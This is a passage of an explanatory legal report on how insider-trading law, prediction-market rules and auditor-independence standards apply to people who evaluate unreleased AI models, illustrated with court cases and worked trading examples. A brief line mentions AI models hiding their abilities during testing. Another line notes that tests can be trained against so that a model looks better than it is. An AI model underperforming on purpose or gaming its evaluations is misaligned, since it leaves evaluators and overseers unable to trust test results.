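The answer changes if the organisation itself trades. The appeals court in *Carpenter* remarked that the newspaper might be free to destroy its own reputation by trading ahead of its columns. An evaluation company that tested a public model at its own expense, bet against the developer's shares and then published accurate results would resemble research firms that do this for a living. It would probably not break insider-trading law, though few people would trust its later reports. It would not be free to trade if its results drew on confidential data, because its duty to the developer would then apply to the trade.

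A 2025 ruling by the same appeals court may also make it harder for prosecutors to rely on wire fraud. The court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, an employee of the online marketplace OpenSea who had bought digital collectibles before the site featured them. It held that an employer's confidential information counts as property under the wire fraud statute only if it has commercial value to the employer. METR gives its reports away, so a defendant could argue that its unpublished conclusions have no commercial value. That argument would not work for Anthropic's training data, which clearly has commercial value.

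### When information is important enough

Information is material if a reasonable investor would likely consider it important. This is hardest to judge when the information concerns an uncertain event, such as a release, a large order or a delay. The Supreme Court set out a test for such events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks. Courts weigh both the event's probability and its magnitude, meaning how much it would matter to the company.

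Suppose a small listed company makes optical parts for data centres and its shares cost $40. Investors think there is a 20% chance that an AI developer will place a huge order, which would add $15 to the value of each share. An evaluator at the developer sees test results for a new model and the plans for serving it to customers, and puts the chance at 80%. The evaluator's estimate of a share's value is therefore $9 higher (60% of $15), more than a fifth of the share price, so a court would very likely consider the information material.

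Now suppose the same order would go to a giant chipmaker whose shares cost $180, and would add only 10 cents to the value of each. The same change in probability is then worth 6 cents a share, which no reasonable investor would care about. Courts do not apply a fixed percentage and can consider more than the arithmetic, but the comparison shows why one test result can be material for one company but not another.

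Information stays nonpublic until it reaches investors generally. In the SEC's view, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Dirks*, proper disclosure requires a public release with broad distribution. A finding redacted from the evaluator's report therefore remains nonpublic after the report is published. The ban on trading lasts as long as the finding is both nonpublic and material, which could be much longer than the assignment.

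Under SEC Rule 10b5-1 (*Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*), an evaluator trades on the basis of such information if she was aware of it when she bought or sold the shares. The SEC does not have to prove that the information caused the trade. Her earlier intention to buy the shares is not a defence unless she properly arranged the purchase beforehand. The rule protects trades under a written plan that she adopted in good faith before learning the information, provided the plan fixed the terms or gave her no further influence over them. She must also wait 30 days after adopting the plan before the first trade.

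Organisations have a separate defence if they can show that whoever made the investment decision did not know the information, and that they had reasonable policies to prevent such trading. A large firm like Accenture can show this, but a nonprofit where the same few people run evaluations and manage the reserves would find it much harder.

### Passing the information to someone else

An evaluator can also break the law without trading, by tipping off someone who does. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and discussed what he found with clients, some of whom sold their shares. The SEC censured him, but the Supreme Court sided with him. It held in *Dirks* that a person may not trade on a tip if the insider breached a duty by giving it and the person knows or should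 know this. The insider breaches that duty only if he benefits personally from the disclosure. Dirks's sources wanted to expose a fraud, so neither they nor he had broken the rule.

The personal-benefit requirement protects evaluators who disclose dangers. If an evaluator told a journalist that a developer was hiding a dangerous failure, and people who heard about it sold their shares, she would not be guilty of tipping unless she had sought some personal benefit. She might still have broken her confidentiality agreement.

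The Court also counted as benefits a better reputation that leads to future earnings and a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades. It unanimously confirmed the rule about gifts in *Salman v. United States* (2016). A Citigroup banker had given secrets to his brother, who passed them on to the banker's brother-in-law, Bassam Salman. The Court held that the banker had benefited by making a gift to a trading relative, even if he got nothing of value in return.

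An evaluator who gives her brother a launch date so that he can buy shares is therefore liable, and so is he if he understands what she has done. If she tells him the date in confidence and he trades without her knowledge, she has probably not tipped him, but he may be liable under the family provision of Rule 10b5-2 for betraying her trust. Securities law covers trades through relatives' accounts, which evaluators' own rules on shareholdings mostly overlook. Paid conversations with investment funds are a more obvious danger, as in the Martoma case, where a doctor leaked drug trial results to a hedge fund manager.

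### Trading the shares of a different company

Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses one company's secrets to trade another company's shares. An evaluator would be doing this if they used what they learned about a lab's unreleased model to buy shares in a chipmaker. Rule 10b5-1 covers "a security of any issuer", but the SEC has taken only one shadow-trading case to trial, against Matthew Panuwat.

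Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that Pfizer was about to buy in 2016. Seven minutes after an email confirmed the acquisition, he bought options on shares in Incyte, a different drug company. The two main pieces of evidence about his intent were that timing and analysts' presentations that named Incyte as one of Medivation's peers, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look*. A California jury found him liable in April 2024. The court fined him $321,197, three times his profit, but declined to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company (Snell & Wilmer, *Fall 2024 Corporate Communicator*).

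The trial court reasoned that the two companies belonged to the same niche of the drug industry, so news about one was material to the other. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that a decision upholding the verdict would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept the theory. An AI developer and its main supplier may be more closely connected than Medivation and Incyte were, because the developer's spending is the supplier's revenue. But as the optical parts example shows, whether a secret is material to a supplier depends on how much of the supplier's business comes from the developer.

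The duty is harder to establish. The law firm Proskauer lists three sources for Panuwat's duty: Medivation's insider-trading policy, which restricted trading in other companies' shares; his confidentiality agreement, which barred him from using the company's information for his personal benefit; and the common-law duty an employee owes to an employer who entrusts him with secrets. The published rules of AI evaluators contain nothing like that trading policy, so a case against an evaluator might have to rest on a confidentiality agreement and the common-law duty.

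On 11 June 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard Panuwat's appeal. They had not ruled by early December. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a lively hearing. Medivation's policy banned trading in "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat argued that the ban covered only the kinds of company listed and that Incyte was none of them. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought the drafters had deliberately chosen broad wording. Judge Lawrence VanDyke thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat and the SEC's reading was a "stretch".

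VanDyke also asked whether a written policy should override the general duty that comes from being entrusted with secrets. Apollo's published rule and Anthropic's condition for evaluators both deal with financial interests in the company under evaluation. If a specific written policy can override the general duty, an evaluator who bought a chipmaker's shares could argue that those rules left her free to do so. A narrow rule might then protect the developer less than no rule would. The law firm expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most, which could leave the broader question open for years.

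### The European rule

European Union law bases liability on having inside information rather than on breaching a duty. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, forbids people to trade using inside information, which it defines as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would be likely to affect their price significantly if made public. The ban covers anyone who has the information through a job, profession or duties, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. If such a person trades, the authorities can presume that she used the information, but she can rebut that presumption.

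This rule avoids several of the difficulties in American law. It would not matter whether Cuban had promised only secrecy, whether METR counted as a temporary insider, or whether an evaluator had announced her plans to everyone involved. A stranger who overheard two evaluators discussing an unreleased model on a train could usually trade in the United States, because she would owe nobody a duty, but she could not trade in the EU if she ought to have realised that it was inside information. Shadow trading also needs no special theory in the EU, because the regulation expressly includes information that relates to a company indirectly.

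The regulation applies to securities that trade on European venues, wherever the buyer lives. An evaluator in Berkeley could break European law by using a developer's secret expansion plans to buy shares in ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and is listed in Amsterdam. The regulation generally does not cover shares in private companies such as OpenAI, though American law does. The regulation also requires inside information to be precise, which could exclude a general impression that AI progress is speeding up.

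In *Dirks*, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would bar people from trading merely because they have material nonpublic information. It did so partly because the rule might discourage analysts, who question company officers as part of their work and make share prices more accurate. That worry is reasonable for analysts but applies much less to evaluators, whose access to unreleased models isn't meant to help investors value shares.

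### An evaluator buys a supplier's shares

To see how the elements of US law fit together, suppose an employee of a nonprofit evaluator in California is working inside Anthropic. In March she learns that an unreleased model can finish in a day projects that took its predecessor a week, and that Anthropic plans to offer it widely and needs far more optical equipment. She tells nobody and buys 2,000 shares of the optical-parts supplier at $40 each, for $80,000. In May Anthropic releases the model and the supplier announces the equipment order. The share price already included $3 for a 20% chance of a $15 gain, so it rises by the remaining $12. She sells at $52 and makes $24,000.

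The shares are securities, and when she bought them she knew about the results and plans, which were not public. Together, the results and plans were worth about $9 a share in expectation, so they were very probably material. She also hid the trade from both her employer and Anthropic, which was deceptive if she owed either of them a duty of loyalty.

The SEC would rely first on her duty as an employee, as in *O'Hagan*, and then on the contract with Anthropic. A clause limiting use of the information to the evaluation would satisfy even the strict reading in *Cuban*, but if the contract only required secrecy, the SEC would have to rely on its disputed rule. Her lawyer's best defence would be that she bought shares in a company other than Anthropic. That defence will be much weaker in California if the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict against Panuwat. If the court orders a new trial, her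 case could depend on whether her written obligations plausibly covered suppliers.

If she loses, the SEC can demand the $24,000 and a penalty of up to three times as much, for a total of up to $96,000. It would not have to show that anyone on the other side of her trades had lost money. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Ongkaruck Sripetch, the defendant in an unrelated fraud case, argued that the SEC must show such a loss, and the Ninth Circuit disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* in June 2026. Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges if they could prove that she acted willfully, as they did against O'Hagan, who was originally sentenced to 41 months.

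The evaluator would be harder to find than Panuwat, who bought minutes after an email, because she knew about the model for weeks and could have bought on any day. Investigators would need to link her name to both the trade and the project, and the supplier would have no reason to know she existed.

### What the law leaves untouched

Insider-trading law under section 10(b) applies only to purchases and sales, so an evaluator who bought Anthropic stock before she had inside information may keep it throughout an assignment. This is true even if she had planned to sell and changes her mind because she learns that the next model is excellent, although she then profits from inside information.

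The American rules are also hard to apply to knowledge about a whole industry. Rule 10b5-1 refers to information about a particular security or its issuer. Evidence that AI research is moving twice as fast affects chipmakers, power companies, software firms and perhaps the entire stock market. If an evaluator responded by buying a fund that holds hundreds of technology companies, she would be trading a security, but the SEC would have trouble showing that her information was about that fund or material to it. Such a fund may be the most natural investment for somebody who has seen an unexpectedly capable model.

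Section 10(b) also does not cover every profitable use of a secret. In *O'Hagan*, the U.S. Supreme Court stated that the statute's prohibition would not apply if a misappropriator put the information to "other use" than trading securities. The evaluator could use the same March test results to start a company or negotiate a higher salary at a rival, though trade-secret law might restrict her. She could also use them to bet on the launch date through an event contract, which falls mainly under a different set of federal rules.

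## Betting on AI releases and test scores

The two leading prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, sell event contracts on elections, wars, the weather and AI. Customers can buy either "yes" or "no", as Fisher (2026) explains in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*. If a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. The buyer of the matching "no" contract pays the other 70 cents, and the winner collects the dollar.

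### Why an evaluator may know the answer

Some contracts are bets on whether a developer will release a named model by a certain day. Evaluators can often work out the date from their own schedule, but they can't be sure of it. The developer may postpone the launch or open the model only to a few customers, which may not count as a release under the contract's terms.

Traders can bet on whether a model will reach a given benchmark score by a deadline. An evaluator may have run the same test weeks earlier. Her result could differ from the official one, since scores depend on the tools and computing time the model gets. But a small difference won't matter if the contract's threshold is 60% and she measured 75%.

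Polymarket and Kalshi have also offered contracts on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month. They have settled these contracts using the leaderboard on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An evaluator working with only one developer has some of the information needed to predict the winner, but a rival could release a stronger model. An organisation like METR, which has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could know much more.

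### How much a bettor can make

The evaluator in the earlier example paid $3,000 for 10,000 contracts at 30 cents each and made a profit of $7,000, a return of 233% within days. A bettor who pays 30 cents for a contract with a true 30% chance of paying out makes nothing on average. Even an evaluator who is only 80% sure of the launch would gain an average of 50 cents a contract, though she would have a one-in-five chance of losing her whole stake.

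But she could buy that many contracts at 30 cents only if enough people were willing to sell at that price. In a thin market, she would soon use up the cheapest offers and have to pay more. Suppose the offers look like this:

| Contracts on offer | Price of each | Cost | Profit if the launch happens in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 cents | $600 | $1,400 |
| 2,000 | 40 cents | $800 | $1,200 |
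| 2,000 | 55 cents | $1,100 | $900 |
| 2,000 | 75 cents | $1,500 | $500 |
| 2,000 | 90 cents | $1,800 | $200 |
| 10,000 in total | 58 cents on average | $5,800 | $4,200 |

The same 10,000 contracts now earn her $4,200 instead of $7,000, before fees. Her purchases have also pushed the price from 30 to 90 cents, which anyone watching the market can see. She could buy more slowly and hope that new sellers appear, but the launch is only days away. Betting suits someone who has a few thousand dollars and knows one precise fact. Someone with a lot to invest would probably prefer a large listed company's shares, because they could invest far more without visibly moving the price.

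### Proven, alleged and suspected cases

OpenAI has confirmed one case of an employee using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff in early 2026 that the company had dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades, so it is unclear whether the bets concerned a model.

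In the largest case at a technology company, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. The charges have not been proven. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked up confidential search data and then bet on Google's annual list of its most-searched people, using the name "AlphaRaccoon" on Polymarket. It alleges that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that the market gave the eventual winner, the singer d4vd, almost no chance when Spagnuolo bet on him. Google said that any employee could open the tool he used, but that betting on what it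 showed was a serious breach of company policy.

The alleged profit was only about 44% of the money at risk, a modest return for someone who knew the answers. One bet helps explain why. Fortune (2026) reported that he staked $937,688 on Bianca Censori, the wife of the musician Kanye West, not coming first, at an average implied probability of about 85%. That must be the probability that she would not come first, because otherwise this bet alone would have earned more than $5 million. At 85 cents on the dollar, it would have earned roughly $165,000. Long shots pay many times the stake, but few people will take the other side of a large bet on one, so someone betting millions may have to put most of the money on outcomes that others already expect.

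The evidence about other bets on OpenAI is much weaker. Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks trading data, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. Ground News reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before the company launched its web browser. An insider might use a new account to make one large, well-timed bet, but so might an outsider who had heard a rumour. A search for suspicious winners will also always turn up some who were just lucky. Nobody has publicly tied these accounts to OpenAI staff or to an evaluator.

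The case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, may decide the law. Prosecutors say he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and bet about $34,000 on Polymarket that Maduro would lose power. He allegedly made more than $400,000. He pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to open on 7 December.

### The federal rule on derivatives

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States and enforces the Commodity Exchange Act. Section 6(c)(1) of the act and the commission's Rule 180.1 forbid deception in connection with the contracts it oversees. According to de Silva's *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (2026), the commission finalized the rule in 2011 and modelled it on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Neither rule expressly bans insider trading. Rule 180.1 covers insiders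 through the misappropriation theory, which comes from securities law, according to *CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Today's General Counsel, 2026).

Derivatives law nonetheless allows more trading on inside knowledge. Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) quotes the commission's view that traders in these markets have long used "lawfully obtained material nonpublic information". An agricultural company, for example, may trade on its own unpublished crop forecast. An evaluator also obtains her information lawfully, but it belongs to the developer. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* warns that using a company's confidential information to place bets can breach an existing duty to that company.

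An evaluator's bet is in some ways a simpler case than her purchase of a chipmaker's shares. A launch date is clearly material to a contract about that date, and it doesn't matter whether the contract concerns the company that supplied the secret. But the uncertainty from the Cuban case about freelancers who promised only secrecy also applies to bets.

Government testers face a stricter rule. Section 4c(a)(4) of the act bars federal employees and agents from trading for personal gain on nonpublic information that they learned through their jobs and that may affect the price of a commodity or swap. Prosecutors need not show that the employee deceived anyone. The section also covers people who knowingly trade on a federal employee's tip or on information stolen from an agency. It would apply to a CAISI tester who traded on a model's launch date, but not to a METR employee who learned the date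 from the developer. According to PBS's *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, the charges against Van Dyke include using and stealing government information.

### Swap or wager

All of this depends on whether an event contract is a swap, a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates. The act's definition includes contracts on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Van Dyke's lawyers say he was gambling, and that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. At a hearing in October, Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. Prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The question was left for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

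Other courts have been sceptical about sports contracts. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the platform Novig, ruling that Novig's contracts were not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Another judge there had ruled against Kalshi in July. That ruling deepened a split among the courts, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*.

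The argument that event contracts are swaps is stronger for AI releases than for football. A new model can change its developer's revenue and the share prices of rival companies, and a company that builds on the old model might reasonably want to insure against the new one's release. The argument is weaker for contracts on a leaderboard rank or a score on an obscure test, although investors watch some of these closely.

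If the contracts turn out not to be swaps, prosecutors can still rely on wire fraud. Spagnuolo's lawyers contest that too, arguing in a motion to dismiss that the search data had no commercial value to Google, as described in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The Chastain ruling supports that argument, but it would help an evaluator less, because a developer's launch plans plainly have commercial value. The lawyers also argue that US law doesn't reach a foreigner who bets from Zurich on a site run by a company ostensibly based in Panama. An evaluator in London, unlike one in Berkeley, could try the same defence.

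Clearer rules may take a while. In March 2026 the CFTC began asking for comments on possible regulations, a process that the law firm Akin expects could last a year or longer. Akin thinks regulators may look harder at contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group, as most contracts on AI launch dates do. In Congress, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill in January 2026 to stop federal officials from using inside information to bet on government actions and political outcomes, but it would not cover private evaluators.

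### What the platforms forbid

Every Polymarket user must agree not to bet using inside information, as Judge Garnett pointed out to Van Dyke's lawyers. Kalshi also bans this and, as a federally regulated exchange, must police its customers. In February 2026 it announced penalties against two of them, a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

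Kalshi noticed the MrBeast video editor because about $4,000 of trades had "near-perfect" success, according to *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026). Kalshi suspended the editor for two years and demanded $20,397.58, which JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* breaks down into $5,397.58 of profits and a $15,000 penalty. MrBeast then fired the editor. Kalshi can therefore catch small bets, at least when somebody keeps winning. An evaluator who placed a single bet on a launch would have no series of wins for Kalshi to notice.

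In June, SUN MEDIA's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reported that Kalshi would ask traders in some sensitive markets about their employment and set up a channel for whistleblowers. Questions about employment would catch evaluators only if Kalshi knew which organisations had access to which developers' unreleased models. A check for OpenAI employees would miss an Apollo researcher who sits beside them. A further problem on Polymarket's main site is that people can trade under pseudonyms. Outsiders could find 13 suspicious accounts there because bets are public, but they could not identify the owners.

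### Whether informed bets help the public

Some people think insiders should be free to bet because their bets make prices more accurate. If somebody who knows about a launch planned for Thursday bets enough to push a contract's price from 30 to 90 cents, everybody else learns that a launch is probably near. The legal scholar Henry Manne made a similar argument about trading shares in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information and regarded their bets as a useful "signal".

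The argument is most persuasive when a developer is hiding something the public ought to know. If a model is about to pass a dangerous threshold and the developer has redacted the evidence, a market price that reflects what evaluators know might be the only public warning.

An evaluator's bet can inform the public only by revealing something she promised to keep secret. If her purchases move the price, the developer's rivals can infer the launch date from the change. Otherwise, the public learns nothing, and she only takes money from the people who sold to her. An agricultural company that trades on its own crop forecast can decide whether the profit is worth revealing the forecast. The developer made no such choice when it shared its information with the evaluator so that she could test a model.

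A market price is also a poor way to report a danger. It doesn't show what the model did or how the evaluator tested it, and readers can't tell her bet from one based on a rumour. She could give far more detail in a published finding or a report to the authorities, and she wouldn't need to bet money to do either.

An evaluator's bets could even make the public worse informed. She profits only if she buys before other people learn what she knows, so she has a reason to delay publication until she has finished buying. Katten's *Know the Outcome?* notes that one of Kalshi's two offenders could control the outcome and the other only knew it. An evaluator could do both if a contract depended on a score that she measures and publishes, because she could raise or lower the score by changing how hard she works to get the best out of the model. If ordinary bettors come to expect to be betting against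 evaluators, they may also stop offering AI contracts at reasonable prices, and prices would then reflect fewer bets.

Evaluators can still improve public forecasts by using published results, and METR's warning to its staff about prediction markets leaves room for this.

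## How auditors are kept from profiting from clients

To punish an evaluator for a trade or a bet, somebody has to prove what she knew, why it mattered and whom she deceived. Financial auditors face the same law, but they are also barred from owning shares in a company they audit, and enforcing that ban requires none of this proof. An audit firm can check by comparing an auditor's brokerage statement with its list of clients. Owning a single share breaks the rule, even if the auditor bought it ten years ago, has learned nothing since and never sells.

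The American rules exist mainly to prevent bias. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, and an auditor who owns shares in the company has a reason to overlook bad news. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), quoted in The Dig's *Auditor independence*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. As a side effect, barring auditors from owning a client's shares removes the easiest way to profit from its secrets. But the rules leave large gaps where an auditor could make money from those secrets without becoming biased.

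### Who may own what

Under Rule 2-01, the SEC (2021) does not recognise an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge the client impartially. The rule lists relationships that automatically fail this test. Its main ban on investing in a client applies to the audit firm and to "covered persons", a much larger group than the people who do the audit. It includes the specialists they consult, everyone who supervises the work up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone who recommends the lead partner's pay. It also includes partners and managers who have provided the client with at least ten hours of other services, and every other partner in the lead partner's office. Many of these people will never open the client's files, but a partner in the same office could still pressure the team or overhear its findings.

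Relatives face different limits depending on how close they are.

| Person | Shares in the client | Work for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Covered person | None | None while she works for the audit firm |
| Her spouse, partner or dependants | None | No accounting or financial oversight role |
| Her parents, siblings and adult children | No controlling stake and no reported stake above 5% | No accounting or financial oversight role |
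| Her friends, housemates and former partners | No specific limit | No specific limit |

The ban on direct investments in a client applies to any amount and covers bonds and options as well as shares. It also covers an investment club's holdings if the auditor takes part in the club's decisions. She may own part of a diversified fund that holds the client's shares, provided that she and the others covered by the rule own no more than 5% of the fund. The 2021 text also limits a covered person's credit card balance with a client bank to $10,000.

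This would apply to Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, whose sister holds a founder's stake in the company he is evaluating, but not to one whose sister owns $20,000 of its shares. Only insider-trading law would cover that sister's trades.

The timing of the ban would be worth copying. When a firm takes on a new client, covered persons have to sell their shares in the client before the firm signs the engagement letter or starts work, whichever comes first, so they sell before they learn anything from the work. An evaluator who discovers six weeks into the work that she owns the developer's shares is in a worse position, because selling them then could be insider trading. A covered person who inherits a client's shares or receives them as an unsolicited gift has up to 30 days to sell.

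### Taking a job with a client

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress added a cooling-off period in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit as an employee of that firm during the year before the current audit began. Rule 2-01 extends this to other people who can influence the financial statements, such as directors and the general counsel. The rule exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

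The wait can be much longer than a year. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December and it files its annual report every 1 March. An auditor who last worked on its accounts in June 2026 wants to become its finance chief in December 2027. Under the rule, the audit of the 2027 accounts began on 2 March 2027, the day after the company filed its previous report, and she had worked on the accounts within the year before that. If she took the job, her old firm would lose its independence even though she had waited 18 months.

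Under SEC staff guidance from August 2003, an accounting firm loses its independence if one of its auditors joins a client before the cooling-off period ends. Section 206 likewise bars the firm from doing the audit but does not bar the auditor from taking the job. This works reasonably well for financial audits, since a listed company that loses its auditor has to announce the fact and find another. In AI evaluation it could backfire, because a developer could get rid of an evaluator it disliked by hiring one of the evaluator's staff. A cooling-off rule for evaluators would therefore need to bind the individual as well as the firm.

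The cooling-off period also does not stop auditors from joining a client's rival. An auditor can leave the audit of one carmaker and become finance chief at another the next day, provided she did not also work on the second company's audit. The move may put the first carmaker's secrets at risk, but it does not make that company's audit more biased.

Under Rule 2-01, people who move from a client to its auditor may not take part in or influence an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. By that standard, one of Bak-Coleman's complaints about METR looks weaker, because Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI by September 2025 and the *Frontier Risk Report* he worked on covered February and March 2026. Luke Hewitt's case comes closer to breaking the rule, because OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the safety documentation of a model he later helped to test. As a consultant, he might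 fall outside the clause on former employees, but the SEC also considers whether a relationship puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work.

Rule 2-01 also covers job negotiations with clients, which AEF-1's checklist omits. The largest audit firms must require partners and covered persons to report promptly when they are negotiating a job with a client. The firm must then immediately take the person off that client's audit and review the work already done. METR reviewed the work of its researcher who had discussed a job with Anthropic, and it disclosed the talks publicly, which Rule 2-01 does not require. But an audit firm would also have had to remove the researcher as soon as the talks began.

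### Using what an auditor knows

Accountants' ethics codes, rather than Rule 2-01, cover what an auditor does with information. Professional bodies in many countries adopt or adapt the code published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Section 114 of that code requires accountants to keep confidential information from their work secret and bars them from using it for their own or anyone else's advantage. The bar on use continues after an accountant stops working for the client, but an accountant who changes jobs or takes on a new client is "entitled to use prior experience".

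Suppose an auditor has audited several online retailers. She has learned that errors in stock figures usually come from returned goods, and she may use that knowledge in any job. She may not use her knowledge that one retailer will close its German warehouse in March. The case is harder if her new employer asks whether to charge for returns, and she saw one client's profits rise after it began doing so. The code has no precise test for this. A sensible approach is to ask whether she could have learned this from any of several clients or only from one.

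AI evaluators could make much the same distinction between experience, such as knowing how to build a test that catches a model hiding its abilities, and confidential information, such as knowing that a particular lab tried a training method and gave it up. This would be difficult because few companies build the most capable models, so much of what an evaluator learns could only have come from one or two of them.

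The ethics code covers much more than the ban on shares does. It restricts how accountants use a client's information, so it also applies to buying a supplier's shares, betting on a launch date, starting a company or doing a friend a favour. But enforcing it requires proof that the accountant used the information, which is as hard to establish as it is in an insider-trading case. The ban on shares is narrower but easier to check. AI evaluators' published policies include parts of such a ban, but almost nothing like the ethics code's broader rule.

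### When auditors broke the rules

Auditors may break even an easily checked rule if nobody checks. In January 2000 the SEC released an independent consultant's report on PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), then the world's largest accounting firm. PwC had asked its American staff to report their own breaches of the independence rules. They reported 8,064, and 1,301 of the 2,698 partners admitted to at least one. Almost a third of the breaches involved a client's shares or share options. Random checks then found that 77.5% of partners had failed to report at least one breach, and the consultant estimated that about 86.5% of all partners had broken the rules. The offenders included 31 of the 43 partners on the firm's board and its US leadership committee.

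The report did not show that these partners had traded on clients' secrets, and many had probably just lost track. A 1998 merger had created PwC and given partners from each side a new set of companies whose shares they could not own. In November 2000 the SEC adopted new rules on auditors' investments and jobs, in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. It reduced the number of people whose investments could affect a firm's independence but expected much more of the firms' controls. Under the rules, a firm can keep its independence after one person's innocent mistake if it corrects the problem promptly and has adequate controls. For the largest firms, these must include annual training, annual testing, a way to discipline offenders and an automated system that identifies partners' and managers' investments. A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff could do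 most of this with a spreadsheet, but Accenture, with hundreds of thousands of employees, would need something closer to PwC's system.

A ban on holdings could not have stopped Scott London, who ran KPMG's audit practice in the Los Angeles region, because a friend did the trading. Between 2010 and 2012 London told the friend, a jeweller named Bryan Shaw, about unannounced results and mergers at five KPMG clients, including the nutrition company Herbalife and the shoe company Skechers. Shaw made more than $1.2 million trading on the tips and gave London cash, a Rolex watch and other gifts. London pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison in 2014.

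KPMG resigned as auditor of Herbalife and Skechers in 2013 and withdrew its opinions on several years of their accounts. Herbalife hired PwC to audit three of those years again, and the new audit led to no material changes. As far as anyone found, London's misuse of the information had not corrupted the audit, but the client still lost its auditor. Similarly, if one of an AI developer's evaluators sold tips, the developer might have to get a sound evaluation repeated because nobody would trust the first one.

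KPMG's other scandal involved hiring from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of audit firms' work. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the regulator planned to inspect. A PCAOB employee who hoped to work for KPMG supplied further lists. KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm dismissed six people in 2017, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

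The leaked lists were very useful to a firm about to be inspected, though they had no obvious value to stock traders. An evaluator's test plans could be just as useful to an AI developer. If someone who designed the tests went to work for the developer, the developer could train a model to pass them, and the results would make the model look better than it is. Evaluators therefore have their own secrets to protect, and a duty owed only to the developer would not cover those secrets.

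Regulators are reconsidering parts of this system. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, suggested that the PCAOB could revise or rescind temporary ethics rules it had adopted more than two decades earlier. CAQ's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* describes a three-step plan that includes updating the SEC staff's answers to common questions about independence. Critics see an attempt to relax the rules, but Hohl told a conference in June that "nothing could be further from the truth", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*.

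### How far the comparison holds

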